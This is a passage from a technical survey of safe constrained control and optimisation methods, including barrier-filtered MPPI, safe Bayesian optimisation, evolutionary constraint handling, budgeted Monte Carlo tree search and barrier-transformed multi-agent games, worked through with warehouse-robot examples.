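*C-Free-Uniform* (Cao, Moorthy and colleagues, 2025) changes the sampling distribution by training a neural network to spread samples evenly over the collision-free space, given a local map. The training examples exclude positions from which a collision within the 1.2-second horizon is inevitable. In difficult navigation tasks with 4,096 samples, the method succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 33.0% for standard MPPI. It offers no hard guarantee, because the network can be wrong and the planner refines the best-scoring sampled path with an ordinary MPPI update.

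*BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate the probability that each rollout satisfies each constraint, then multiplies the rollout's usual weight, exp(−S/λ), by these probabilities. A rollout with a low estimated probability of being feasible therefore has almost no influence. However, if every rollout has a 1% chance of being feasible, the factor of 0.01 cancels when the weights are normalized, just as the penalty did. The paper says that the method can bound the probability of violation, but it does not prove a bound.

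Its evidence is also weak. The network learned from 1,000 simulated rollouts and explained only 8% of the variance on held-out data (R² = 0.08). As the paper describes them, its 113 inputs are the robot's state and planned controls, but not the positions of the obstacles, which move. In simulated quadrotor flights among 3 to 15 obstacles, the method had fewer collisions than classic MPPI in the most complex scenarios, but its average distance to moving obstacles was similar and it ran at a lower control frequency. A version of MPPI with a fixed penalty never reached the target, which suggests poor tuning as much as a weakness of penalties.

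A penalty can work better if it adapts to errors in the model. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, compare each predicted state with the one the robot reaches. When the error grows, their planner enlarges the obstacles, raises the penalty and narrows the spread of the samples. It also raises the temperature, because small differences in score mean little when the model is wrong.

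In tests on a simulated vehicle whose actuators responded much more slowly than the model assumed, the method raised the success rate from 64% to 94% over 50 trials and cut the average number of steps in violation from 4.2 to 0.6. The vehicle took 7% longer to reach the goal. On a two-joint arm, success rose from 56% to 96%, and the arm reached its goal sooner. The method's probability bound covers only the state at the end of the planning horizon. It assumes that ordinary MPPI is already safe enough when the model is accurate, and that the model mismatch does not grow during the horizon.

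### A barrier inside every rollout

Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, put a *safety filter* between the planner and the system. The planner proposes an action v, and the filter replaces it with

$$u^*=v+\frac{(L_g h)^{\top}\,\max\{0,-\omega\}}{L_g h\,(L_g h)^{\top}+h^2/\gamma},\qquad \omega=\dot h(x,v)+a\,h(x).$$

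Here ω is the amount by which v satisfies the barrier condition, and L_g h = ∇h(x)ᵀg(x) is the effect of the action on the rate of change of h. If ω is non-negative, the filter does not change v. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1, suppose the planner proposes 3 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the walkway. Then ω = −3 + 1 = −2 and L_g h = −1, so the filter reduces the speed to about 1 m/s. The term h²/γ relaxes the condition a little when the robot is far from the edge and vanishes at the edge.

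The planner applies this filter at every step of every rollout, so it scores the motion the robot would actually carry out. It then filters the averaged action too. In the left-and-right example, the average still points at the obstacle, but the filter stops the robot before it collides. The robot may then remain stuck in front of the obstacle.

Under the theorem, a system that starts in the certified set stays in it for as long as the solution of its equations exists. The theorem assumes an exact model in continuous time, sufficiently smooth functions and no limit on the size of the action. The action must also be able to affect h at every edge point where the system would not otherwise move inwards. The guarantee comes from the filter, so it holds for any number of samples. Rabiee and Hoagg demonstrated the method on a simulated ground robot with limits on position and speed.

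With several constraints, the obvious barrier is the smallest of the individual values, but this minimum has corners where it has no derivative. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore use a smooth *soft minimum*,

$$h_\rho=-\frac1\rho\,\ln\sum_{j} e^{-\rho\,h_j},$$

which is never larger than the true minimum. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, show that this can close a gap that is actually open. When k barriers tie for the minimum, the soft minimum is lower by at least (ln k)/ρ. In one of their examples, a vehicle has to pass between two round obstacles, and at the centre of the gap both barriers equal 0.606. With ρ = 1, the soft minimum there is 0.606 − 0.693 = −0.087, so the filter treats the gap as forbidden. With ρ = 2, it is 0.26 and the gap is open. Extra samples cannot find a way through a closed gap, since the filter turns every rollout away from it.

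Coker and Cui keep the true minimum and handle the points where it is not differentiable by enforcing the condition for every barrier whose value is within a small tolerance of the lowest. Their filter solves a small optimisation problem for the closest action that satisfies all these conditions. They prove that the certified set is invariant in continuous time if this problem always has a solution and the resulting actions stay bounded. The problem may have no solution when two barriers require incompatible actions.

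In the gap experiments, none of the 1,050 soft-minimum runs below the predicted threshold got through, and nearly all ended in deadlock. All 3,000 runs well above the threshold succeeded. Those 3,000 exclude the narrowest round-obstacle gap, which the exact-minimum version crossed in 60% of runs without ever reaching the goal. None of the 4,950 runs violated a constraint, so the exact minimum improved task success rather than safety.

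A larger ρ would also narrow the difference, but it causes numerical problems. In a map with nine constraints, the soft-minimum version had no violations for ρ up to 50, but 34 at ρ = 200 and 53 at ρ = 1,000. The exact version had none. A filter that enforced only the lowest barrier produced violations and made the controls chatter. Coker and Cui do not report computing times, which matter because the filter must solve its problem at every step of every rollout.

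### Correcting the plan after averaging

Yin and colleagues' Shield-MPPI uses a discrete-time barrier condition, h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − β)h(x_k), with β between 0 and 1. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − β)^k h(x₀), so a system that starts in the safe set and satisfies the condition at every step never leaves it. Each rollout's score includes a penalty for violating this condition. After averaging the rollouts, the method adjusts the plan with gradient steps to reduce any remaining violation.

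The proof applies only if the final plan satisfies the condition, and the algorithm does not ensure this. To run in real time, it takes a fixed number of gradient steps and may stop before removing the violation. Yin and colleagues call this repair step a heuristic but also describe the controller as guaranteeing safety. On a racing platform, they report that the controller reduced potential crashes to almost zero and drove 10–15% faster, with less than 0.5% of the samples that MPPI used. It runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Rabiee and Hoagg object to this kind of two-layer design because the planner still uses samples on unsafe trajectories, and a plan can score well by breaking the condition slightly at several points.

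To keep the limits, Didier and colleagues solve the same least-squares problem but require the plan to obey the dynamics, satisfy every constraint and end in an invariant set. In the left-and-right example, the plan y now minimises ½(y − 1)² + ½(y + 1)² = y² + 1 outside the obstacle, so it passes at +0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0. If the original average is feasible, the constrained problem returns it unchanged.

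Didier and colleagues combine this step with *reachability analysis*, which computes the largest invariant set in advance. An earlier method, DualGuard-MPPI, uses this set to override any sampled action that would take the system outside it. Didier and colleagues also use the set to guide the samples. A gradient-based solver then starts from the averaged plan and uses it as a target, and the solution becomes the next nominal sequence.

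The table gives the share of successful runs, followed by the share with a collision:

| Task | Gradient-based MPC | Plain MPPI | DualGuard-MPPI | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles, 100 runs | 26% / 71% | – | 91% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
| Racing, simple car model, 50 tracks | 32% / 68% | – | 96% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Racing, model with tyre slip, 50 tracks | 42% / 58% | 0% / 38% | – | 98% / 0% |

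The constrained average accounts for only part of the result. When it was the only link, 55% of runs in the navigation test ended in a collision. Using the MPPI plan only as a starting point for the solver reduced this to 15%, and using all three links reduced it to zero. The combined method in the second row does not use the constrained average, because tracking the MPPI plan slowed the car.

If the solver met every constraint exactly, the plan would stay within the limits of the model, and the invariant end set would ensure that a feasible plan existed at the next step. The experiments do not meet this condition because they use soft constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty. When the solver finds no feasible plan, they fall back on the previous one. For the car with tyre slip, the reachability analysis also uses a simpler model, because analysing all eight state variables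 would require too much computation.

Even for the simple model, it takes about 20 minutes per environment on a high-end graphics card. In a real-time simulation, each planning step took 20 ms on average, compared with 9 ms for MPPI alone and 1 ms for the gradient-based planner. The slowest step took 28 ms, longer than the 25 ms available at 40 updates per second. The car still completed ten laps without a collision, while both simpler planners crashed.

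### Learning both the model and the barrier

The barrier methods above start with a model and a barrier. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both, in a method they call PECTS. An ensemble of networks predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next state. Another network learns the barrier h from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. An action passes the safety check if

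$$h(\mu)-L\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\;\ge\;\kappa\,h(x),$$

where L limits how steeply h can change, and κ = 0.95 in the experiments. Suppose that h is 0.4 now, L = 1 and the predicted spread √(tr Σ) is 0.005. The value of h at the predicted mean must then be at least 0.38 + 0.005 = 0.385.

When part of a sampled plan fails the check, the planner replaces everything up to that point with a safe opening from another sample. Averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one, so the planner uses the MPPI average only to centre a second batch of samples. It checks those too and executes the first action of the best one. If it finds no acceptable plan in five attempts, it switches to a recovery mode, in which it drops the constraint and looks for the plan with the largest safety margin.

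The guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. It applies to the real robot if the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside the true safe set, the robot starts there, and every step passes the check by a margin at least as large as the effect of the model's errors. It also requires limits on the random variation in h.

In practice, the bound is useful only over short periods, because it depends on the current barrier value multiplied by κ^K. That factor is 0.28 for 25 steps and 0.08 for 50. In one recorded episode, the bound was close to zero for 25 steps (half a second) but rose near obstacles for 40 and 50 steps. Episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps. Kaypak and colleagues also calculated the bound with the true noise distribution, which a robot would not normally know.

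The experiments covered six combinations of robot and task, with five policies trained for each combination and each policy tested on 200 simulated episodes. PECTS had no violations and reached the goal in 98% to 100% of episodes in the navigation tasks. A planner with a similar learned model and a large fixed penalty also had no violations in five of the six combinations, but only 89.5% of its episodes were safe in the sixth. That planner earned 4% to 7% more reward than PECTS on the path-following tasks, but PECTS reached more goals.

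These figures describe the trained policies. Early in training, the search often failed and triggered the recovery mode. The method also relies on some built-in knowledge of braking, since the sensor on the robot with momentum enlarges obstacles according to the square of the approach speed.

### From theorem to running controller

Each proof leaves out some part of the controller that actually runs. The table shows whether each guarantee survives a finite number of samples, discrete time steps and a learned barrier:

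| Method | Finite samples | Discrete time steps | Learned barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe MPPI | yes | not proved | not covered |
| Exact-Safe MPPI | yes, if the filter has a solution | not proved | not covered |
| Shield-MPPI | only if the repair removes every violation | yes, under the same condition | not covered |
| Reachability-guided MPPI | only if the solver meets hard constraints | yes, under the same condition | not covered |
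| PECTS | yes, while the search finds a plan that passes | yes, as a probability over K steps | yes, if its set is truly safe and the margin covers model error |
| BC-MPPI | no proof | no proof | no proof |

A filter that updates only at fixed intervals can let the robot go too far between updates. In the one-dimensional example, with a = 5 per second and an update every 0.3 seconds, the continuous-time condition permits 5 m/s at 1 m from the walkway. The robot then travels 1.5 m before the next update and ends half a metre inside the walkway. Coker and Cui acknowledge that their theorem does not directly extend to such steps. In their experiments, the executed trajectories stayed in the certified set when the filter ran every 2 milliseconds. A discrete-time condition prevents overshoot at the updates but does not check the states between them, so a fast robot could still clip a thin obstacle.

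A learned barrier adds a condition that is hard to verify. Kaypak and colleagues show a trained barrier that marks every unsafe state on one map as unsafe, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it would do so on other maps. Even a combination with no violations in its 1,000 test episodes could have a violation rate as high as about one in 330 episodes, at 95% confidence, if the episodes were independent.

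## What do Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary search and tree search do about constraints?

The samplers in the previous sections draw infeasible candidates freely and then rank, penalise or filter them. Safe Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, tries never to run an infeasible candidate. Evolutionary search often keeps some on purpose, because they can lead to better feasible ones. Constrained tree search may choose a course of action whose cost exceeds the limit, but only with a probability that keeps the average cost within it.

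### Trying only what looks safe

Suppose the warehouse robot starts braking at a line 4 m from the walkway, and an engineer wants to find the highest speed at which it still stops in time. Each trial measures the margin, which is the distance left between the robot and the walkway. A negative margin means the robot has entered the walkway. *Bayesian optimisation* suits problems like this, which have few parameters and trials that take a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the trials so far. For each untried speed x, the model gives a predicted margin μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the speeds already tried.

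SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this model to decide which settings the robot may try. It allows a setting only if the lower end of the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) is at or above the safety limit. If β = 2 and the limit is 0, a speed with a predicted margin of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m passes, because its lower bound is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 m. With the same predicted margin but a standard deviation of 2 m, the lower bound is −1 m and the speed fails. It may pass later, once trials at nearby speeds have reduced the uncertainty.

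A variant popular in robotics applies this test directly. The original algorithm, as described by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the margin can change with the setting. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

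where ℓ is the lower bound, d the distance between the settings and h the safety limit. The robot's stopping distance is v²/4, so at speeds up to 3 m/s its margin changes by at most 1.5 m for each extra metre per second. If the lower bound at 2 m/s is 1 m, the robot may therefore try speeds up to about 2.67 m/s.

The search needs at least one safe setting to start from and works outwards. At each step it considers the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and it tries the one with the widest interval. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) separates the two tasks, expanding the safe set first and optimising within it afterwards. (SafeOpt originally maximised the same quantity that it kept above the limit. Later versions model the safety quantities separately, as the speed example requires.)

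SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the robot tries during learning is safe. But if the margin varies from run to run, "safe" refers to the mean margin, so a single run at a speed SafeOpt classed as safe could still end in the walkway.

### Are the bounds valid?

The theorem holds only if the true function stays inside the intervals everywhere and throughout the search. One value of β that ensures this is

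$$\beta_t=\|f\|_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\tfrac1\delta\det\big(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_t\big)\Big)}.$$

Here R bounds the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed by the model, and K_t contains the similarities the model assigns between the settings tried so far. The term ‖f‖_k is the *RKHS norm* (reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm) of the unknown function. It measures how much the function varies, as judged by the model's similarity function, or kernel. With a common choice of kernel, a function with one smooth bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and one with two such bumps far apart has a norm of √18 ≈ 4.2. This term is difficult because an engineer who doesn't know the function has no obvious way to work out its norm.

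The formula always gives a β larger than the norm. If the norm is 10, the lower bound for the speed that passed above is less than 3 − 10 = −7 m, and that speed can't pass until its standard deviation falls below 0.3 m. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations instead used a heuristic, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. Each version ran 10,000 times per function, and the versions that used the formula had an allowed failure probability of 1%. Final performance is the percentage of the distance from the safety limit to the function's maximum:

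| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8 |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8 |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5 |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7 |
| Lipschitz-only version | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9 |

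The average violation rate in the second row looks acceptable, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. Using a valid norm eliminated the violations, but nearly a third of runs then never got started. Overestimating the norm as a precaution made this problem much worse.

The last row is LoSBO, the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Its safety test does not use the Gaussian process. If the noise never exceeds E and the robot measures y at setting x, the true value at x is at least y − E, and the true value at x′ is at least y − E − L d(x, x′). The algorithm adds x′ to the safe set when this lower bound is at least h. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, and a poor choice of β can only slow the search. There is no proof that the search will explore well.

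LoSBO also had an advantage in these experiments, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. An engineer wouldn't know the true function and would have to get L another way. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It computes an over-estimate of the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, but locally, so that the search can explore more widely where the function is smooth. However, no finite set of trials can exclude a narrow dip between them, so any such estimate depends on some further assumption about the function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that safety can't currently be ensured in practice if it depends on a numerical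 bound on the norm.

One advantage of the slope limit is that it can sometimes be derived from physics, as it was here from the braking formula. It can still be wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the margin changes by up to 3 m for each metre per second, twice the assumed limit.

SafeOpt and LoSBO also search over a grid. With 100 values per parameter, three parameters give a million grid points and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three parameters. Because LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around tried settings, their extension to a moderate number of parameters can run an ordinary local search inside each ball. It keeps the same safety guarantee.

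### Keeping infeasible candidates on purpose

An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidates, selects the better ones and produces new candidates by mixing and randomly changing them. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, selects by drawing pairs and applying three rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
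3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

None of the rules trades off the objective against the violation, so there is no penalty coefficient to choose. Like the constrained cross-entropy method, they select for feasibility first, but here a feasible candidate has an advantage as soon as it appears, even if the rest of the population is infeasible.

Deb showed why the choice of penalty coefficient matters on a standard problem, the design of a welded beam. With a coefficient of 1, 13 of 50 runs never found a feasible design. With large coefficients, every run found one, but the best designs were mostly more than 50% worse than the optimum because the population converged on the first feasible design it found. Deb's rules, which need no coefficient, were tested on a two-variable problem whose feasible region is a thin crescent covering 0.7% of the space.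 They found a feasible point in all 50 runs and came within 1% of the optimum in 29 of them. An earlier method that needed a coefficient found no feasible point in 11 runs.

The optimum of that problem lies on the edge of the crescent, where strict rules can waste useful candidates. In the two-route example, the best policy takes the walkway with probability p = 0.25 and uses the whole budget of 5. A candidate with p = 0.26 uses 5.2 and is infeasible. One with p = 0.05 is feasible but far from the optimum. Strict ranking places p = 0.05 higher, although slightly changing the p = 0.26 candidate is much more likely to produce a policy near the best one. The problem grows with the number of constraints that meet at the optimum. If six meet at right angles, only one in 64 small random steps from the optimum is feasible. Infeasible candidates can also help a search move between separate feasible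 regions.

*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) therefore lets some infeasible candidates win. The algorithm sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective wins. Otherwise, the algorithm compares them by objective with probability P and by constraint violation with probability 1 − P. With P = 0.45, the candidate at p = 0.26 would win 45% of its direct comparisons with the one at p = 0.05. Setting P to 0 gives strict feasibility-first ranking.

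Each setting was run 30 times on 13 benchmark problems. Strict ranking did worse than P = 0.45 on six of them and about the same on the rest. Four of the six have equality constraints, which make the feasible region extremely thin, and another has a feasible region made of many separate spheres. But strict ranking did about as well as P = 0.45 on five other problems whose optimum also lies on a boundary, so a boundary optimum alone does not make infeasible candidates worth keeping.

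Raising P slightly, to 0.475, improved most results, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs then found a feasible solution. That problem has eight variables and six constraints, all of which are active at the optimum. Deb had come within 0.15% of the optimum using strict rules and extra measures to keep the population diverse. The best tolerance for infeasible candidates therefore depends on the problem, much as the best penalty coefficient does, although a single value of P worked reasonably well on most of the benchmarks.

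Unlike Wen and Topcu, Runarsson and Yao also ran the same search with a penalty that rises on a fixed schedule in place of the ranking. The penalty version did worse on most problems, which indicates that the ranking was responsible for much of the improvement. In *A ranking-based evolutionary algorithm for constrained optimization problems*, Hu, Cheung and Wang (2007) tolerate infeasible candidates only near the boundary, by treating a band around the feasible region as part of it.

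Like the cross-entropy method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a Gaussian and moves it towards the best ones. It also adapts an overall step size, but *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018) notes that this mechanism does not work properly under constraints. One remedy is to score candidates with the augmented Lagrangian. In the two-route example, with a multiplier of 0.2 and a quadratic weight ρ of 0.02, the slightly infeasible policy with p = 0.26 scores almost exactly 7, which ranks it above the policy with p = 0.05, which scores 6.84. The search can therefore approach the boundary from both sides. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses a score of this kind, with separate weights for each constraint, to search for control policies.

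Dufossé and Hansen (2021), in *Augmented lagrangian, penalty techniques and surrogate modeling for constrained optimization with CMA-ES*, tested the combination on problems with up to 28 constraints. It failed in some cases, and fitting a model to the constraints overcame some of the difficulties. Large numbers of variables are also a problem. For 5,000 variables, a full covariance matrix has 12.5 million distinct entries, so *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) ran a version that keeps only the diagonal. This version improved the objective by 1.2% in about the first 5,000 of 500,000 evaluations, then made no further progress. The paper used it as a baseline for a competing method, so better tuning might have helped.

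All of these methods evaluate infeasible candidates throughout the search, so they suit simulation better than trials on a real robot.

### Carrying a budget down a tree

*Monte Carlo tree search* plans by simulation when there are finitely many actions. From the current state, it grows a tree whose branches are actions and their random outcomes, runs simulations from promising branches and passes the results back to the root. A tree can plan a different response to each outcome, whereas the samplers in the previous two sections mostly score fixed sequences of actions.

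Early constrained versions of tree search used a Lagrange multiplier. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes one such algorithm, which adjusts the multiplier after every simulation according to the estimated cost at the root. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) object in *Threshold UCT* that, until the multiplier settles, the search collects data from policies that are either too cautious or too risky.

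Their own algorithm, T-UCT, stores a trade-off curve at each node instead of a single value. The curve records the highest expected return that the planner thinks it can get from there for each expected cost. In the two-route example it runs straight from the detour, with a cost of 0 and a return of 6, to the walkway, with a cost of 20 and a return of 10. To choose an action, the planner finds the corners of the curve on either side of the budget d, with costs c_low and c_high, and takes the costlier option with probability

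$$\frac{d-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}=\frac{5-0}{20-0}=\frac14.$$

This is the best feasible policy, with no multiplier to adjust. The planner then has to update the budget to match the route drawn. The budget becomes 20 for the walkway, because the robot is now committed to that route, and 0 for the detour, which keeps the average at 5.

The planner also has to divide the budget among outcomes it doesn't control. Suppose the robot has a budget of 2 and will end up in aisle X or aisle Y with equal probability. In X, incurring 4 units of cost yields 8 units of reward, while in Y the same cost yields 2. The best plan sets the budget to 4 in X and 0 in Y. Its average cost is 2 and its average reward is 4, compared with an average reward of 2.5 if the robot used a budget of 2 in either aisle. T-UCT finds this division from the curves of the two outcomes.

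Subtracting costs from the budget as they occur can break the constraint. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action costs 10 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost alone uses up the whole budget. If the robot incurs no cost and then spends the 5 units still in its budget, the total expected cost is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. T-UCT's update prevents this by keeping the estimated sum of the expected immediate cost and the expected remaining budget within the old budget. Kurečka and colleagues found that RAMCP, an earlier planner that ignores cost while it builds the tree, sometimes raised its budget so much that it effectively ignored the constraint.

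T-UCT has been proven to exceed the budget in expected cost by no more than a chosen ε, provided that a feasible policy exists and the algorithm runs enough simulations per decision. The theorem doesn't specify how many simulations are enough, and it bounds only the average cost.

The experiments used grid mazes with traps and a model of Manhattan traffic with about 10²¹ states. In the Manhattan model, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each maintenance job and incurs a cost of 0.1 for each job it accepts but finishes late. Each of about 4,000 configurations ran 300 times. On the large problems with a non-zero budget, T-UCT met the constraint in 80% to 100% of configurations and RAMCP in at most half. In Manhattan, T-UCT's measured average cost was within budget in about 74% of configurations. This rises to 100% with a statistical test and a tolerance of 0.05, but that tolerance equals the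 cost of half a late job per run. The multiplier-based planner met the constraint more often in Manhattan, but it refused almost every job and earned up to ten times less.

Maintaining the curves takes time, so T-UCT ran only about 300 simulations per decision on the small mazes, compared with 900 for the multiplier-based planner and 1,900 to 2,600 for RAMCP. T-UCT still found nearly optimal trade-offs. Kurečka and colleagues did not combine it with neural networks. They point out that ConstrainedZero, another 2024 method, which does use neural networks, solves a different problem, with a chance constraint and deterministic policies.

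| Family | What it assumes | When the constraint holds | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | A safe starting point, and a correct bound on the norm, or on slope and noise | At every trial: with high probability for SafeOpt, with certainty for LoSBO | About three parameters on a grid; moderately more with local search |
| Evolutionary search | Infeasible trials do no harm | For the final candidate, if the search finds a feasible one | Worked on benchmarks with up to 20 variables; one version stalled at 5,000 |
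| Tree search with trade-off curves | A simulator and finitely many actions | On average over episodes, with enough simulations | Copes with very many states, but the tree grows quickly with the number of actions and the horizon |

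## How can several players learn at once without leaving the permitted states?

In every method so far, a single learner has chosen all the inputs to the system. Suppose instead that two warehouse robots carry a long shelf down an aisle. The shelf's sideways offset x from the planned line depends on what both robots do. The walls are 1 m to the left of the line and 2 m to the right, so x has to stay between −1 and 2. Each robot's reward is higher when the shelf is near the line and lower when that robot does more of the work. The robots learn while carrying the shelf, so they have to keep it off the walls even while their policies are still poor.

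### One system, several objectives

This is a *non-zero-sum differential game*, the continuous-time version of the general-sum games in the first section. Kamalapurkar, Klotz and Dixon (2013), in *Concurrent learning-based online approximate feedback-Nash equilibrium solution*, write the shared dynamics and each player's objective as

$$\dot x=f(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)\,u_j,\qquad J_i=\int_0^\infty\Big(x^{\top}Q_i\,x+\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_j^{\top}R_{ij}\,u_j\Big)\,dt.$$

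The function f gives the motion when nobody acts, and g_j gives the effect of player j's input u_j. Player i wants J_i to be small. The matrix Q_i sets how much it minds deviations from the target at x = 0, and R_ij sets how much it minds player j's effort. (Control theorists call J_i a cost, but it works like a negative return and is separate from the constraint cost of earlier sections.)

Let V_i(x) be the amount that player i still has to pay from state x when everyone follows the equilibrium policies. If these value functions are smooth, they satisfy

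$$u_i^*=-\tfrac12 R_{ii}^{-1}g_i^{\top}\nabla V_i,\qquad 0=x^{\top}Q_i\,x+\sum_{j}u_j^{*\top}R_{ij}\,u_j^*+\nabla V_i^{\top}\Big(f+\sum_j g_j\,u_j^*\Big).$$

The equations on the right are the *coupled Hamilton–Jacobi equations*, one for each player. Each sets player i's current cost equal to the rate at which its remaining cost falls. They are coupled because player i's equation contains the other players' inputs, which depend on those players' value functions.

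Suppose the robots set sideways velocities directly, so ẋ = u₁ + u₂, and each minimises the integral of 3x² + u_i². Substituting V_i = px² gives u_i = −px and reduces the equation to 3 + p² − 4p² = 0, so p = 1. Each robot therefore pushes the shelf back at a speed equal to the offset, and its integral from offset x is x². If the robots minimised the sum of their integrals instead, each would push 1.73 times as hard and its integral would be only 0.87x². They push less at the equilibrium because each robot counts all of its own effort but ignores the benefit to the other.

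A differential game can have infinitely many Nash equilibria if policies may depend on the whole history. Kamalapurkar and colleagues therefore consider only policies that depend on the current state.

### Sending the walls to infinity

Nothing in these equations keeps the shelf off the walls. Yang, Vamvoudakis and Modares (2020), in *Safe reinforcement learning for dynamical games*, add limits on every state variable and then use a barrier function to turn the constrained game into an unconstrained one. Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, work through such a transformation for a single controller. They replace each state variable y, with limits a̲ < 0 < ā, by

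$$b(y)=\log\frac{\bar a\,(\underline a-y)}{\underline a\,(\bar a-y)}.$$

For the shelf, with limits of −1 and 2, this is log[2(1 + x)/(2 − x)]. Writing s for the new coordinate b(x) gives these values:

| Offset x | New coordinate s | Change in s per metre |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −2.67 | 10.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 4.06 | 10.3 |
| 1.99 | 6.39 | 100 |

Each time the shelf gets ten times closer to a wall, s moves about 2.3 further from zero, and it would be infinite at the wall. The inverse, x = 2(eˢ − 1)/(eˢ + 2), lies strictly between −1 and 2 for every finite s. This *barrier transformation* rewrites the problem so that every finite value of s is permitted, whereas a control barrier function restricts the actions that a player may take.

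By the chain rule, the new coordinate of a one-dimensional system obeys

$$\dot s=B(s)\Big(f(x)+\sum_j g_j(x)\,u_j\Big),\qquad B(s)=\frac{ds}{dx}.$$

The players then solve an ordinary game with s in place of x. If each robot minimises the integral of 3s² + u_i², its input is u_i = −½BV_i′, and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation becomes 3s² − ¾(BV_i′)² = 0. This gives BV_i′ = 2s, so u_i = −s. When the shelf is at 1.9 m, each robot pushes it back at 4.06 m/s instead of 1.9 m/s.

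However, this is the equilibrium of a different game. At the original equilibrium, the shelf follows ẋ = −2x and never touches a wall, yet the transformation makes both robots push harder, by 50% even when the shelf is close to the line. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that a designer is more likely to have a meaningful objective in the original coordinates, and note that it can be converted. But the original penalty of 3x² never exceeds 12 inside the aisle, so even after conversion it would not rise steeply near the walls as 3s² does.

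### Learning while the system runs

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can solve the coupled equations exactly, so Yang and colleagues learn an approximate solution online with an *actor–critic* method. Kamalapurkar and colleagues describe such a method in detail for unconstrained games. Each player has a critic, a network that estimates V_i, and an actor, a second set of weights that determines the player's input. Replacing the true functions with these estimates in player i's Hamilton–Jacobi equation leaves a difference between the two sides, called the *Bellman error* δ_i. Least-squares updates adjust each critic's weights to reduce this error, and each actor's weights move towards the critic's.

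In the original shelf game, suppose that both critics estimate the value as wx² and both actors push at −ax. The Bellman error is then (3 + a² − 4wa)x². If a starts at 0.8, the error vanishes at w = 1.14. If the actors adopt that value, the critics move to 0.94 and then to 1.03, closing in on the equilibrium at 1. (The actual algorithm adjusts both sets of weights continuously.)

Once the shelf is back on the line, the error is zero whatever w is, so the critics can learn nothing more from the data. Earlier methods added an exploration signal to the inputs, which keeps the system moving so that the data stay informative. Kamalapurkar and colleagues instead use the known dynamics to calculate δ_i at preselected states that the system does not have to visit. They prove that the state and the weight errors are *uniformly ultimately bounded*, meaning they eventually stay within a certain distance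 of zero. The policies therefore come close to the equilibrium but may not reach it.

The players learn at the same time, but each actor's update uses the current actor weights of all the players, so the robots have to share these weights or let one computer run the whole calculation. The theorem would not cover a robot from another company that follows its own policy.

### Why any finite bound would do

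Yang and colleagues state that adding the barrier to the actor–critic method guarantees that the players will not violate the constraints during learning. The argument has three steps:

1. The state starts inside its limits, so s is finite at the start.
2. The learning rule keeps s finite at every later time.
3. The inverse transformation sends every finite s to a point strictly inside the limits, so x never reaches them.

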